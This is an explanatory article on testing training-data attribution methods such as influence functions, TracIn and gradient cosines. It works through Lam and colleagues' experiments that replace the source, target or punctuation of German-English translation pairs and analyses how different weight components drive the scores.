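# Testing training-data attribution by changing one part of a sentence pair

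## Influence scores for sentence pairs and the first tests of them, 2017 to 2021

Training-data attribution methods trace a machine-learning model's output back to the examples the model learned from. For a given output, they assign each training example an influence score, which estimates how much the example contributed. Engineers and researchers use these scores to clean datasets, select training data and find the documents behind a fact that a model repeats. Nobody knows the true contributions for a large model, so the methods have to be tested indirectly.

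One indirect test is to change a single part of an example and see how the score changes. The changed part, or segment, may be a word, a date, a name, a punctuation mark or half of the example. An experimenter can learn something about what the method measures if the score barely changes when the essential word is removed, or drops sharply when only a comma is changed. Machine translation suits this test well because each training example consists of two sentences, and an experimenter can replace either one and keep the other.

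### From a sentence pair to a gradient

When a customer reports a bad translation, the company would like to find the training pairs responsible, delete them and train again. With this problem in mind, Lam, Hasler and Hieber (2022), in *Analyzing the Use of Influence Functions for Instance-Specific Data Filtering*, built an experiment around the German sentence "Noch kommt Volkswagen glimpflich durch." and its English translation, "Volkswagen gets off lightly." The German sentence is the source, the text the model reads, and the English one is the target, the text it learns to produce. The pair whose prediction needs explaining is the query.

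A translation model produces its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the source and the target tokens so far. The loss of a pair is the total penalty for giving the correct tokens less than full probability:

L(z; θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here z = (x, y) is the pair, with source x and target y, and θ are the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The gradient ∇L(z) lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased a little. Training lowers the loss by moving the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient.

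The loss is a sum over target tokens, so its gradient is also a sum, with one term per token. Replacing the full stop after "lightly" with an exclamation mark leaves the terms for the earlier words unchanged. Replacing "Volkswagen" at the start of the target changes the later terms as well, because the model conditions each token on the ones before it. A change to the source affects every term. A single-word edit therefore seldom changes only one term, and the influence score combines all the terms into one number.

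### Influence functions and TracIn

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took a tool from robust statistics and applied it to modern classifiers. They wanted to know how a model's loss on a test case would change if one training example had been missing. Retraining the model once per example would answer that, at a prohibitive cost. Their shortcut is to imagine giving example z slightly more weight in the training loss and to compute how fast the loss on the query q would then change. With the sign chosen so that a positive score means a helpful example, the result is

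S(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves as the weights move in each direction. Its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the loss is flat, where moving the weights barely raises the loss on the other training examples. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front of the whole expression, as do Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, so a helpful example has a negative value in both papers. Readers need to check the sign convention before comparing tables across papers.

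The derivation assumes that the training loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with one lowest point, and that the model's parameters are at that point. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a logistic regression model trained on handwritten digits. They picked a misclassified test image, removed each of the 500 training images with the largest scores in turn, and retrained the model each time. The predicted changes in loss were close to the actual changes.

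Neural networks do not satisfy the assumption. Their loss may curve downwards in some directions, which makes the inverse Hessian unreliable, and with millions of weights the full matrix is too large to store. The usual remedy, which Zhu and Cangelosi review, is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a related matrix with no downward curvature, and to add a small constant along its diagonal, which is called damping. EK-FAC approximates that matrix layer by layer from much smaller factors, which makes influence functions practical for large models.

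Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, left the curvature out altogether. Their method, TracIn, starts from a single training step. A step on example z moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇L(z), where η is the step size. If the step is small, the loss on the query falls by about η ∇L(q) · ∇L(z), the step size times the dot product of the two gradients (multiply them entry by entry and add up). When the gradients point in similar directions, learning z helps with q. When they point in opposite directions, learning z makes q worse. Adding up these amounts over every step that used z gives the example's score. Hardly anyone stores the weights at every step, so the practical version uses k saved checkpoints:

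TracIn(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(q; θᵢ) · ∇L(z; θᵢ), for i = 1 to k

Lam and colleagues simplify further. They ignore the step sizes and take the plain average over checkpoints.

An influence function estimates what would happen without a training example, whereas TracIn divides the fall in the query's loss over training among the training examples. Garima and colleagues argue that TracIn's measure is better when a dataset holds near-copies, because deleting one copy may change nothing even though the copies together matter. The one-step approximation held up well in their small digit classifier, where the estimated and actual changes in loss per step correlated at 0.978. Using checkpoints instead of every training step reduced accuracy more. A single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed with the step-by-step calculation better than the last one did, since late in training the loss has flattened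 and the gradients are tiny. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of interpretability research from late 2026, credits TracIn with avoiding matrix inversion but still names its reliance on selected checkpoints as a threat to accuracy.

Garima and colleagues point out in the TracIn paper that the checkpoint formula also makes sense for an example the model never trained on. The score then estimates the influence the example would have had if training had visited it at each checkpoint. This matters for edited pairs, which are copies of a pair with one segment deliberately changed, because the model has usually not trained on them.

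Either method can use all the weights or only some of them. Garima and colleagues computed scores for an image classifier using only its last layer. The set of weights used is called the gradient component, and the choice strongly affects the scores for translation models.

### Cosine scores and a word-matching baseline

Lam and colleagues observe that, for a given source, a longer target generally produces a larger gradient. A raw dot product therefore tends to give long training sentences large scores regardless of content. To reduce this effect, they divide the dot product by the magnitudes of both gradient vectors to get a cosine. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

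BM25, a much older formula that is standard in search, ranks texts by the words they share with a query and counts rare words for more than common ones. It uses no gradients or anything else from the model, which makes it a useful baseline for attribution. If a method ranks training examples much as BM25 does, then lexical overlap (shared words, whatever they mean) may account for the ranking.

### What a shift in the score forecasts

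Let z be the original pair and z′ the edited one. The score shift is S(z′, q) − S(z, q). Koh and Liang worked out what it means for influence functions by moving a small weight ε in the training loss from z onto z′. The best weights for the model then move at the rate

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ (∇L(z′) − ∇L(z))

Each of the n training examples carries a weight of 1/n, so setting ε = 1/n completes the replacement. Multiply the resulting change in the weights by the query's gradient, and the forecast is

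change in the query's loss ≈ −(1/n) [S(z′, q) − S(z, q)]

A positive shift thus forecasts that the model would do better on the query if the edited pair had stood in the training set in place of the original. The factor 1/n keeps expectations modest: with a million training pairs, a shift of 50 forecasts a fall in loss of 0.00005. (At least one version of Koh and Liang's paper prints an extra minus sign in the line that sets ε to 1/n. The equation that follows it there agrees with the sign above.)

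Calculus can be used here even though text cannot change by an infinitesimal amount, because the derivation gradually shifts training weight from one example to the other and leaves both texts intact. Koh and Liang mention language data as a case where this helps. The result is still a linear extrapolation from the model's current parameters, so it can be wrong when the actual change is nonlinear. Zhu and Cangelosi cite work showing that influence estimates diverge from the results of actual retraining in neural networks.

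Often neither z nor z′ was in the training set. The shift then measures how much more the query's loss would fall from adding z′ than from adding z. For TracIn, the comparison is narrower because it leaves out the effects of any later training. At a given checkpoint, η times the shift in the dot product is how much more a training step on z′ would lower the query's loss than a step on z would.

Cosine scores can't be read as forecasts of the change in loss, as a model with two weights shows. Suppose the score has no curvature term, the query and the original pair both have the gradient (2, 1), and the edited pair has the gradient (6, 0). The dot product with the query rises from 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 to 2 × 6 + 1 × 0 = 12, so a step on the edited pair would lower the query's loss more than twice as much. But the cosine falls from 1 to 12 / (√5 × 6) = 0.894, which would wrongly suggest a smaller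 drop in loss.

In the example, the edit makes the gradient longer and slightly changes its direction, but the cosine reflects only the change in direction. The cosine measures the gain on the query per unit of distance that the weights move. That is a legitimate quantity, but an ordinary training step moves the weights further when the pair has a larger gradient. The cosine and the dot product always have the same sign, so an edit that turns a positive cosine negative has, to first order, turned a helpful pair into a harmful one. If the edit leaves the length of the gradient unchanged, the cosine and the dot product also shift in the same direction. The problem is greatest when the experimenter starts from the query itself, as in the example, because the cosine then starts at its maximum of 1 and no edit can raise it, regardless of how the edit would affect the loss.

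### Randomised weights

The earliest general check on attribution scores came from the neighbouring field of saliency maps, which are images that mark the pixels that mattered to a classifier's decision. By 2018 researchers had many ways to draw these maps and mostly judged them by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the top layer down or one layer at a time, and redrew the maps, which ought to change if they explain what the network learned. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, to above 95% accuracy on the training set, and compared the resulting maps with maps from networks trained on the true labels.

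Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM changed, as they should, when the weights became random. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, hardly changed. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that needs neither a model nor training data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), however, reports that the outcome for a given method depends on the data, and that guided backpropagation also passed when tested on purpose-built images of several objects, only one of which determined the label.

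Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, extended weight randomisation to training examples. They ranked the training set by relevance to a test case twice, once with a trained model and once with a randomly initialised one, and computed the rank correlation between the two rankings. A correlation near zero means the ranking depends on the weights. A measure that compares only the raw inputs, as BM25 does, scores exactly 1 and fails. All five gradient-based measures in the study passed, including the influence function, the dot product of gradients (TracIn with a single checkpoint) and the cosine of gradients. The distance and the cosine between activations in the last hidden layer also passed, although their rank correlations were still about 0.6 on one small dataset.

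Passing the test shows only that scores depend on the model's weights. Scores from a random network can also be informative, as Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*. On untrained image classifiers, influence functions, TracIn and the newer method TRAK all did better than chance, both at finding training examples with flipped labels and at predicting the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. With the language model GPT-2, TRAK scores computed before fine-tuning predicted the retrained models slightly better than scores computed after it (a correlation of 0.182 against 0.161). The paper's explanation is that gradients of an untrained model already point in directions that reduce the loss. Two rankings can evidently be uncorrelated while both carry information about the data, and a test for low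 correlation cannot detect this.

### Same class, same subclass

Hanawa and colleagues added two tests of their own. The identical class test requires the top-ranked training example to belong to the class that the model predicted for the test case. It is meant to rule out absurd explanations, such as that an image is a cat because a similar image was a dog. For the identical subclass test, they merged the original classes at random into two new ones, trained a model to distinguish only those two, and checked whether the top-ranked example still came from the test case's original class. For example, if cats and trucks are both in class A, the top-ranked example for a cat should be another cat. Random merging prevents any natural resemblance between the merged classes from favoring one measure over another.

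They ran the tests on two image datasets, two text datasets and two tables of measurements, using logistic regressions and neural networks. They repeated each run ten times with up to 500 test cases. The average success rates for some of the measures were as follows.

| Measure | Weight randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of raw inputs | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
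| Cosine of last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine of all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product of last hidden layer | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence (cosine form of the influence function) | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Dot product of gradients | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

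Hanawa and colleagues concluded that only the cosine of gradients met all three requirements, and they recommended it. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), which reuses both tests, notes that a random ranking succeeds one time in C when there are C equally large classes. With a recurrent network and news headlines in four classes, the influence function found the right class 24% of the time, no better than chance, while the gradient cosine found it 100% of the time. On the subclass test, the gradient cosine scored 97% for handwritten digits but only 43% for small colour photographs with a comparable network, against 10% for guessing.

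The dot products failed mostly because a few training examples had very large gradients. An example with a large enough gradient ranks first for any query it is even slightly aligned with, so the same odd examples came out on top for test cases of quite different classes. Dividing by the lengths removes the problem where size is the cause. When Hanawa and colleagues used the cosine form of the influence function, it went from 24% to 100% on the news headlines. It only went from 10% to 12% on the photographs, so something else was wrong there, perhaps the curvature estimate.

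The success of the gradient cosine has a less flattering side. For logistic regression the measure splits into two factors:

cosine of gradients = cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′)

The first factor compares the residuals (the predicted probabilities minus the correct label), and the second compares the inputs. The first factor is never negative for two examples with the same label, so agreement between labels is built into the score. The logistic regression for the colour photographs classified only 35% of test images correctly, but comparing its gradients still retrieved an example of the predicted class every time. The residual factor alone did no better than chance on subclasses, which is some evidence that the full gradient contains more than the label.

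It is doubtful whether a good attribution method should prefer training examples from the query's own class. Koh and Liang tested a model that separates the digits 1 and 7. Without the curvature term, every training image with the query's label was scored as helpful and every other image as harmful. With the term, many images with the query's label were scored as harmful, and Koh and Liang considered the result without it incorrect. A method that correctly scores such images as harmful could therefore do worse on the identical class test. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), citing Hanawa and colleagues, treats same-class preference as a bias of certain methods and restricts its candidates to the query's class to offset it. Hanawa and colleagues present the two class tests as tests of plausibility, meaning whether a user would find the explanation convincing.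 The results are valid for that purpose, but they are weak evidence about which examples actually influenced the model.

### Deleting the top-ranked examples

A more direct test is to delete the examples with high scores and train again. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov did this in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), using BERT, a language model then in wide use, trained on 10,000 examples for each of two tasks. The first task was to judge whether a film review was positive or negative. Deleting the tenth of the training set with the highest scores lowered the model's confidence in its prediction by 6.0 points on average, compared with 1.7 for a random tenth. The second task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Deleting the highest-scoring tenth there lowered confidence by 11.6 points, while deleting a random tenth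 made almost no difference. Deleting the most harmful tenth raised confidence by 2.0 points on the second task and by only 0.2 on the first.

This retraining test checks whether an effect predicted by the scores occurs. Such tests have since become the norm. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) describe one as a standard metric and focus on reducing the computation it requires. It measures the correlation between the predicted and actual outputs of models retrained on many random subsets. Han and colleagues' version deletes a thousand examples at a time, so it supports the top of the ranking as a group but does not test the score of any one example.

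### Whole examples and their parts

These tests leave open which shared feature of two texts produces a high score, as an example from Hanawa and colleagues' news data shows. The test headline reported that Kerry was widening his lead in a California poll, with Reuters as the source. The gradient cosine ranked another headline first, "reuters poll: bush holds two-point lead over kerry". Both headlines belong to the world news class, so the match passes the identical class test. But the cosine of the raw inputs, which involves no model, also ranked that headline first. The two texts share a name, an agency, the word "poll" and a subject, and any of these could have produced the match. To separate them, one would have to replace "kerry" in the training headline with another name, keep every other word, and compute the score again, which none of the three tests does.

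Weight randomisation changes the model and keeps the examples fixed, while the deletion test removes whole examples. Garima and colleagues came closer to changing one part of an example and comparing the scores. To evaluate TracIn, they gave a tenth of the training images a wrong label, then ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. For the colour photographs, the first fifth of the list contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with fewer than half for rival methods. They measured how many mislabelled images ranked near the top, but did not compare an image's score before and after its label changed.

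Research on saliency maps had a kind of requirement that influence scores lacked. *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on saliency methods by Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), calls it sensitivity: if two inputs differ in a single feature, that feature must receive a nonzero score. The requirement is easy to state for saliency methods because they score each feature separately. An influence score covers the whole example, so the contribution of one part can only be seen by comparing the score with that of an edited example.

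Han and colleagues made such a comparison by changing the query. They deleted one word from it, recomputed the scores of all training examples and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring examples (the top 0.1%) stayed in that group. In the film reviews, 84% stayed after deleting a word with middling saliency and 65% after deleting the word that most supported the prediction. In the sentence-inference task, the largest change came from deleting the word that most opposed the prediction, after which only 33% stayed. The influence formula is symmetric in its two examples, so editing the query involves the same arithmetic as editing a training example. But changing the query creates a new prediction to explain, and the forecast about replacing a training example does not apply to it.

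For images, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces influence to parts of a training image, down to individual pixels. In one experiment, an artificial patch appeared in some of the training photographs of dogs and in test photographs of ships. As the share of dog photographs with the patch grew, the classifier did worse on the patched ships, and more of the most influential training pixels fell inside the patch.

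The gap is harder to ignore with translation pairs, because the label is itself a sentence and there are no classes, so the two class tests have no direct counterpart. If matching labels raise the influence score in a classifier, shared target words might raise it in a translation model even when the source sentences have nothing in common. Tests on whole pairs cannot detect this, because in ordinary data a similar target nearly always comes with a similar source. Separating the effects of source and target requires artificial pairs that join the target of one sentence to the source of another, which Lam and colleagues constructed in 2022.

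## Replacing the source or the target of a translation pair, 2022

Lam and colleagues built six edited pairs from the Volkswagen sentence. Two keep the English target but replace the German source with an unrelated one, and two do the reverse. The last two change only the closing punctuation mark, one in the source and one in the target. Earlier studies had mostly computed influence from a small part of the network, usually the last layer or the last few. Lam and colleagues suspected that this choice matters in translation, so they scored every edited pair several times, each time with a different gradient component.

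### Two German-English models

The researchers trained a base-size Transformer, the standard translation architecture, on European Parliament proceedings and news commentary. The model had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data), or about 112,000 weight updates.

Lam and colleagues trained two translation models, one with separate large weight matrices for the source embeddings, target embeddings and output layer, and another with a single matrix shared by all three. The source embeddings hold one row of weights per token, which the model looks up when it reads the source. The target embeddings do the same for the preceding target tokens. The output layer also has one row per token and turns the model's internal state into a score for every token that could come next. The two models translated about equally well, scoring 29.99 and 29.78 respectively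 on BLEU, a standard 0-to-100 measure of agreement with human translations.

The TracIn scores come from the checkpoints at epochs 5, 8, 15, 30 and 100, which are mostly early because the held-out loss was changing fastest then. All scores are cosines. Neither model had trained on the edited pairs, so memorisation of them cannot affect the scores.

### What the scores did

| Edited pair | Source embeddings | Output layer | Full model |
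|---|---|---|---|
| Source replaced by a sentence about a £1.35bn project | 0.006 | 0.437 | 0.153 |
| Source replaced by a sentence about products taken off sale | 0.013 | 0.401 | 0.238 |
| Target replaced by a sentence about malware in 2008 | −0.149 | −0.017 | −0.021 |
| Target replaced by "We've made a complete turnaround." | −0.120 | 0.011 | −0.007 |
| Target ends in "!" | 0.973 | 0.843 | 0.950 |
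| Source ends in "!" | 0.873 | 0.940 | 0.899 |

The unedited query scores 1 in every column. The full-model scores come from the model with the shared matrix, while the scores in the other two columns come from the model with separate matrices. Comparing the full-model score with the others in a row therefore also compares two different models.

Attribution computed from the output layer gives a score of 0.437 when an unrelated German sentence about a building project is paired with the correct translation, "Volkswagen gets off lightly." The score is about zero when the correct German sentence is paired with a wrong translation. Attribution computed from the source embeddings gives a score of almost zero for an unrelated source and a modest negative score for an unrelated target.

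An appendix repeats the test with "Selbst die britische Queen hat ihn schon geadelt." and its translation, "Even the British Queen has bestowed an honour upon him.", and the results follow the same pattern. When the source is replaced, the scores are 0.401 and 0.280 for the output layer and 0.024 and 0.004 for the source embeddings. When the target is replaced, they are −0.043 and 0.001 for the output layer and −0.125 and −0.141 for the source embeddings. The full-model scores for a replaced source, 0.358 and 0.275, are higher than in the Volkswagen example.

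Lam and colleagues had only four hand-made replacements per query, so they drew replacements from the other 3,003 pairs in the same news test set and averaged the size of the scores. They also report averages for the Queen sentence.

| Query and component | Source replaced | Target replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen, source embeddings | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| Volkswagen, output layer | 0.428 | 0.021 |
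| Queen, source embeddings | 0.007 | 0.051 |
| Queen, output layer | 0.350 | 0.0145 |

The output-layer examples are typical in size, but the four published source-embedding scores for a replaced target are roughly two and a half to four times the average. The paper does not specify whether "mean magnitude" is an average of absolute values or the absolute value of an average, in which positive and negative scores would cancel. Neither would show how often the score was negative. The repeated tests change the replacement sentence but keep the query fixed, so the evidence still covers only two queries.

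Lam and colleagues write that the output layer has a "stronger response" to pairs with a random source, meaning that those pairs get higher scores. The phrase can mislead, because replacing the source changes the output layer's score less (a fall of about 0.6 from the unedited pair) than replacing the target does (a fall of about 1). With the source embeddings, the score falls by about 1 for a new source and about 1.1 for a new target. The source embeddings give high scores only when both halves of the pair are kept, whereas the output layer still gives a substantial score when only the target is kept.

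### Why a shared target scores high in the output layer

Lam and colleagues report this pattern but don't derive it. The derivations from here on are based on standard gradient formulas and checked against the paper's numbers where possible.

At target position t the model has an internal state hₜ, a list of numbers that depends on the source and on the target tokens before t. The output layer multiplies hₜ by its weights V and converts the results into probabilities pₜ. Let the error eₜ be pₜ with 1 subtracted at the correct token. It has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, negative for the correct token and positive for the rest. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, give the gradient for each row of V, which is that row's entry of eₜ times hₜ. Adding up the positions gives

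∇L(z) = Σₜ eₜ hₜᵀ

The dot product of two such gradients, with positions t in the query and u in the edited pair, is then

∇L(q) · ∇L(z′) = Σₜ Σᵤ (eₜ · e′ᵤ) (hₜ · h′ᵤ)

Garima and colleagues derive the product for a layer that sees one input per example, where the sum has a single term. Wang, Mittal and colleagues extend it to sequences in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024). They use it to save memory, since it gives the dot product without building the gradients. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) uses the same factorisation. For an edited pair, the factorisation is useful because it separates overlap between prediction errors from overlap between internal states.

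Take the error overlap first. If both positions have the same correct token a, it equals

(1 − pₜ(a)) (1 − p′ᵤ(a)) + Σ pₜ(k) p′ᵤ(k), for all k other than a

Neither part can be negative. Suppose the model gives "lightly" a probability of 0.6 after the correct German source and 0.01 after the sentence about the building project. The first part alone is 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.396. If the correct tokens are different, say a and b, the overlap is

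−p′ᵤ(a) (1 − pₜ(a)) − pₜ(b) (1 − p′ᵤ(b)) + Σ pₜ(k) p′ᵤ(k), for all k other than a and b

When each prediction gives the other's correct token a probability of 0.001, the negative parts total less than 0.002 in magnitude. The sum over the remaining tokens is also small unless both predictions favour the same wrong token.

Most of the error overlap therefore comes from shared target tokens, and the largest contributions come from those to which the model assigns low probability. A full stop with a predicted probability of 0.99 in both pairs contributes only about 0.0001. BM25 similarly gives extra weight to rare words, but it uses word counts instead of the model's predicted probabilities.

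The source affects the product only indirectly, by changing the predicted probabilities and the internal states. If only the source is replaced, the model still receives the same target tokens at every position, so the internal states for the two pairs depend partly on the same input. They also depend on the source, which now differs, and this is presumably why the score falls to about 0.4 instead of staying near 1. The algebra explains why the score should be well above zero but does not give the exact value.

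It also suggests that the raw dot product could behave more oddly than the cosine. In the example with "lightly", the first part of the error overlap is 0.396 between the query and the mismatched pair, but only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 between the query and an exact copy of itself. The model assigns the mismatched pair a lower probability, so that pair has a larger gradient. Unless the internal states are very different, the output layer's dot product would rank the mismatched pair above the exact copy. This cannot happen with the cosine, because an exact copy always scores 1.

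The same applies outside translation. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains that when developers fine-tune a chat model on instructions, the loss covers only the answer's tokens. The prompt then plays the role of the source and affects the output-layer gradient in the same indirect way.

### Why an unrelated source scores near zero in the source embeddings

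A row of the source embeddings affects the loss only if its token occurs in the source. All other rows have a gradient of exactly zero. With g_w for the gradient of the row for token w, the dot product reduces to

∇L(q) · ∇L(z′) = Σ g_w(q) · g_w(z′), for tokens w that occur in both sources

Two German sentences with no token in common would score exactly 0, however well the model handled either of them. In practice, most sentences share a full stop, and translation models normally append an end-of-sentence symbol, so the score is usually small but not 0. The Queen sentence also shares "die" with one of its replacements, "Nur fehlten die Beweise.", and that pair has the highest score of the four, 0.024. The other replacement shares "hat" but scores only 0.004, so a shared word does not guarantee a high score.

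The score of 0.004 is therefore no evidence that the model detected that the replacement source was unrelated. The sentence "Bislang hat der Autobauer Glück gehabt." (So far the carmaker has been lucky.) is close in meaning to the Volkswagen sentence but shares only the full stop and the end symbol with it, so its source-embedding score would probably be near zero too. Lam and colleagues did not test a paraphrase, which would have separated the effect of meaning from that of wording.

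Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), however, use the same identity for text classifiers in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* and find that the start and end symbols can contribute substantially to the dot product. They compare two examples about disliking someone or something, "I don't like him" and "She doesn't love to read", each with a matching premise. The examples share no words, yet the symbols contribute 1.15, but −0.05 when the comparison is with an example that has a different meaning. So the symbols can reflect meaning without shared words, at least in a classifier. The average of 0.004 for the Volkswagen sentence suggests that they contributed little in the translation model, but every replacement was unrelated in meaning, so the experiment couldn't have shown much of this effect.

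When the source stays the same and the target changes, every row of the query's gradient has a matching row in the other example's gradient, and the score can take any value. That value depends on the rest of the network, because each row's gradient is backpropagated from the loss through all the layers above. Yeh and colleagues show this with the word "not", which contributes 0.34 for two examples that use it in the same way and have the same label, and −0.12 when the labels conflict.

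Replacing the source removes nearly all the terms from the sum, while replacing the target keeps the terms but changes their directions. The tenfold gap between 0.04 and 0.004 should therefore not be read as measuring how much more the source embeddings depend on the target.

### One exclamation mark

The punctuation edits seem to test whether a trivial change has a trivial effect. It mostly does, with scores between 0.843 and 0.973 in the Volkswagen table. Lam and colleagues point out that, with separate matrices, the score for the component on the edited side falls most. An exclamation mark in the target lowers the output-layer score to 0.843 and the source-embedding score only to 0.973, while one in the source lowers them to 0.940 and 0.873. They found the result for the changed target hard to interpret in the model with the shared matrix.

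A drop of 0.157 in cosine for one exclamation mark is still large compared with the drop of about 0.6 for an entirely different source. The gradient is a sum over tokens, and the drop is large because the model gave the exclamation mark a low probability, which makes its error at that token large. The terms for "Volkswagen gets off lightly" do not change, because the mark comes after them. A cosine of 0.843 means that about 29% of the edited gradient's squared length (1 − 0.843²) is perpendicular to the original gradient. One mark matters less in the Queen sentence, as expected from its longer translation. The cosine there is 0.905, so the perpendicular share is about 18%.

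In the source embeddings, the full stop and the exclamation mark have different rows, so neither adds to the dot product. If nothing else changed, the cosine would fall by the mark's share of the squared gradient length, about 13% for the Volkswagen sentence and 9% for the Queen sentence. If the words, the mark and an end symbol all had equal shares, the mark's share would be 14% and 10%. The match may be a coincidence, since the model divides some words into several tokens, but it suggests that a punctuation mark contributes about as much to the source embeddings' gradient as an average word.

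These edits don't show how a small change that matters, such as replacing "Volkswagen" with "Toyota", affects the scores. Lam and colleagues test something closer to this later in the paper, where they plant wrong months and countries in the training data.

### How the output layer dominates a combined score

Combining all three matrices, an obvious remedy, gave a score that followed the output layer, even though the matrices have the same number of weights. Lam and colleagues concatenated the gradients of the source embeddings, target embeddings and output layer and took the cosine of the result. For the Volkswagen sentence with a replaced source, the combined score was 0.339 and 0.319.

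The reason is that the cosine of joined vectors is a weighted sum of the separate cosines. For joined gradients a and b with components a_c and b_c,

cos(a, b) = Σ w_c cos(a_c, b_c), where w_c = |a_c| |b_c| / (|a| |b|)

Each w_c depends only on the lengths of the gradients, not on the number of weights in the component, so a component with long gradients has most of the influence. The w_c add up to 1 if both gradients divide their length among the components in the same proportions, and to less than 1 otherwise.

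Lam and colleagues do not publish the lengths, but their punctuation edits allow an estimate. Changing one mark should barely alter how a gradient's length divides among the components, so the w_c should add up to nearly 1 and be about the same for both edits. The two published combined scores then determine the w_c. For the Volkswagen sentence, they are roughly 0.72 for the output layer and 0.14 for each set of embeddings. For the Queen sentence, they are about 0.76 for the output layer, 0.15 for the target embeddings and 0.09 for the source embeddings.

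The estimate can be tested on the replaced pairs, which played no part in it:

| Edited pair | Volkswagen, published | Volkswagen, calculated | Queen, published | Queen, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First replaced source | 0.339 | 0.356 | 0.319 | 0.341 |
| Second replaced source | 0.319 | 0.323 | 0.200 | 0.246 |
| First replaced target | −0.040 | −0.036 | −0.036 | −0.040 |
| Second replaced target | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.003 | −0.006 |

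The calculated values are close to the published scores, given that those are rounded averages over five checkpoints. They are too high for every replaced source, as expected if an unrelated source changes how the gradient's length divides among the components. So about three quarters of the combined score comes from the output layer, and the source embeddings have too little weight to correct it.

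It is doubtful that this proportion reflects what happens in training. Lam and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients, so a component with large gradients does not take correspondingly large steps. Garima and colleagues note that the step in their derivation should change for Adam, although they expect the checkpoint formula to keep its form. A combined score that accounted for the optimiser might give the source embeddings more weight.

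### When one matrix does all three jobs

Sharing the matrix is common because it saves memory with little loss in performance. Press and Wolf, who proposed the three-way version for translation, cut an English-German model from 165 million weights to 79 million, and its test score rose slightly, from 16.79 to 17.15 BLEU. They had noticed that about 85% of the word pieces in their joint vocabulary occurred in both languages.

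For attribution, the drawback is that the source embeddings no longer have their own gradient. The shared matrix's gradient is the sum of three gradients, one for each job, so the dot product of two such gradients has nine terms. Three compare gradients from the same job, and six compare gradients from different jobs, for example the query's source side with the edited pair's output side. Press and Wolf point out that the output job gives every row a nonzero gradient at every step, so a source token's row in one example now always has a nonzero gradient in the other, and an unrelated source no longer gives a near-certain zero. "Volkswagen" makes the mixing worse in this example because the name occurs in both the German and the English sentence, and both uses may draw on the same rows. "Queen" does the same in the other example.

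Lam and colleagues' scores from the shared matrix alone fit this account: 0.240 and 0.320 for the Volkswagen sentence with a replaced source, and −0.030 and −0.016 with a replaced target. Lam and colleagues suggest that the dominance of the output layer may explain the difference. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) provide independent support in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*. They trained a language model of about a billion weights with a shared matrix and logged where the matrix's gradient came from. Over the first 1,000 steps, the output side supplied about 70% of the gradient norm and the input side 30%, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. The weights estimated above imply almost the same ratio between the output layer and the target embeddings in Lam and colleagues' model. The agreement may be partly accidental, because their earliest checkpoint falls some 5,600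 updates into training and their matrices were separate.

The full-model column is harder to interpret because it adds all the layers between the embeddings and the output. Those layers lower the score for the Volkswagen sentence with a replaced source (from 0.240 to 0.153 and from 0.320 to 0.238) but raise it for the Queen sentence (from 0.284 to 0.358 and from 0.168 to 0.275). With opposite results from only two sentences, we cannot tell what the middle layers contribute. Lam and colleagues also do not give full-model scores for these pairs from the model with separate matrices, which would have isolated the effect of sharing.

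Lopardo and colleagues separated the input and output gradients of a shared matrix with a few lines of monitoring code that did not change training. The same technique could extract the source-side gradient from a shared translation matrix, which would allow a source-side score and restore the first column of the table. Later researchers have disagreed about which layers to use.

### What a mismatched pair should score

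Lam and colleagues think the output layer's preference for matching targets may make it harder to find the training pairs behind a bad translation. That is reasonable, but it does not mean the score of 0.437 is wrong. Training on "Volkswagen gets off lightly." paired with any German sentence makes that English sentence somewhat more probable in general, so the query's loss may well fall. A positive score for the mismatched pair could be an accurate prediction of that effect, even though a translator would consider the pair worthless.

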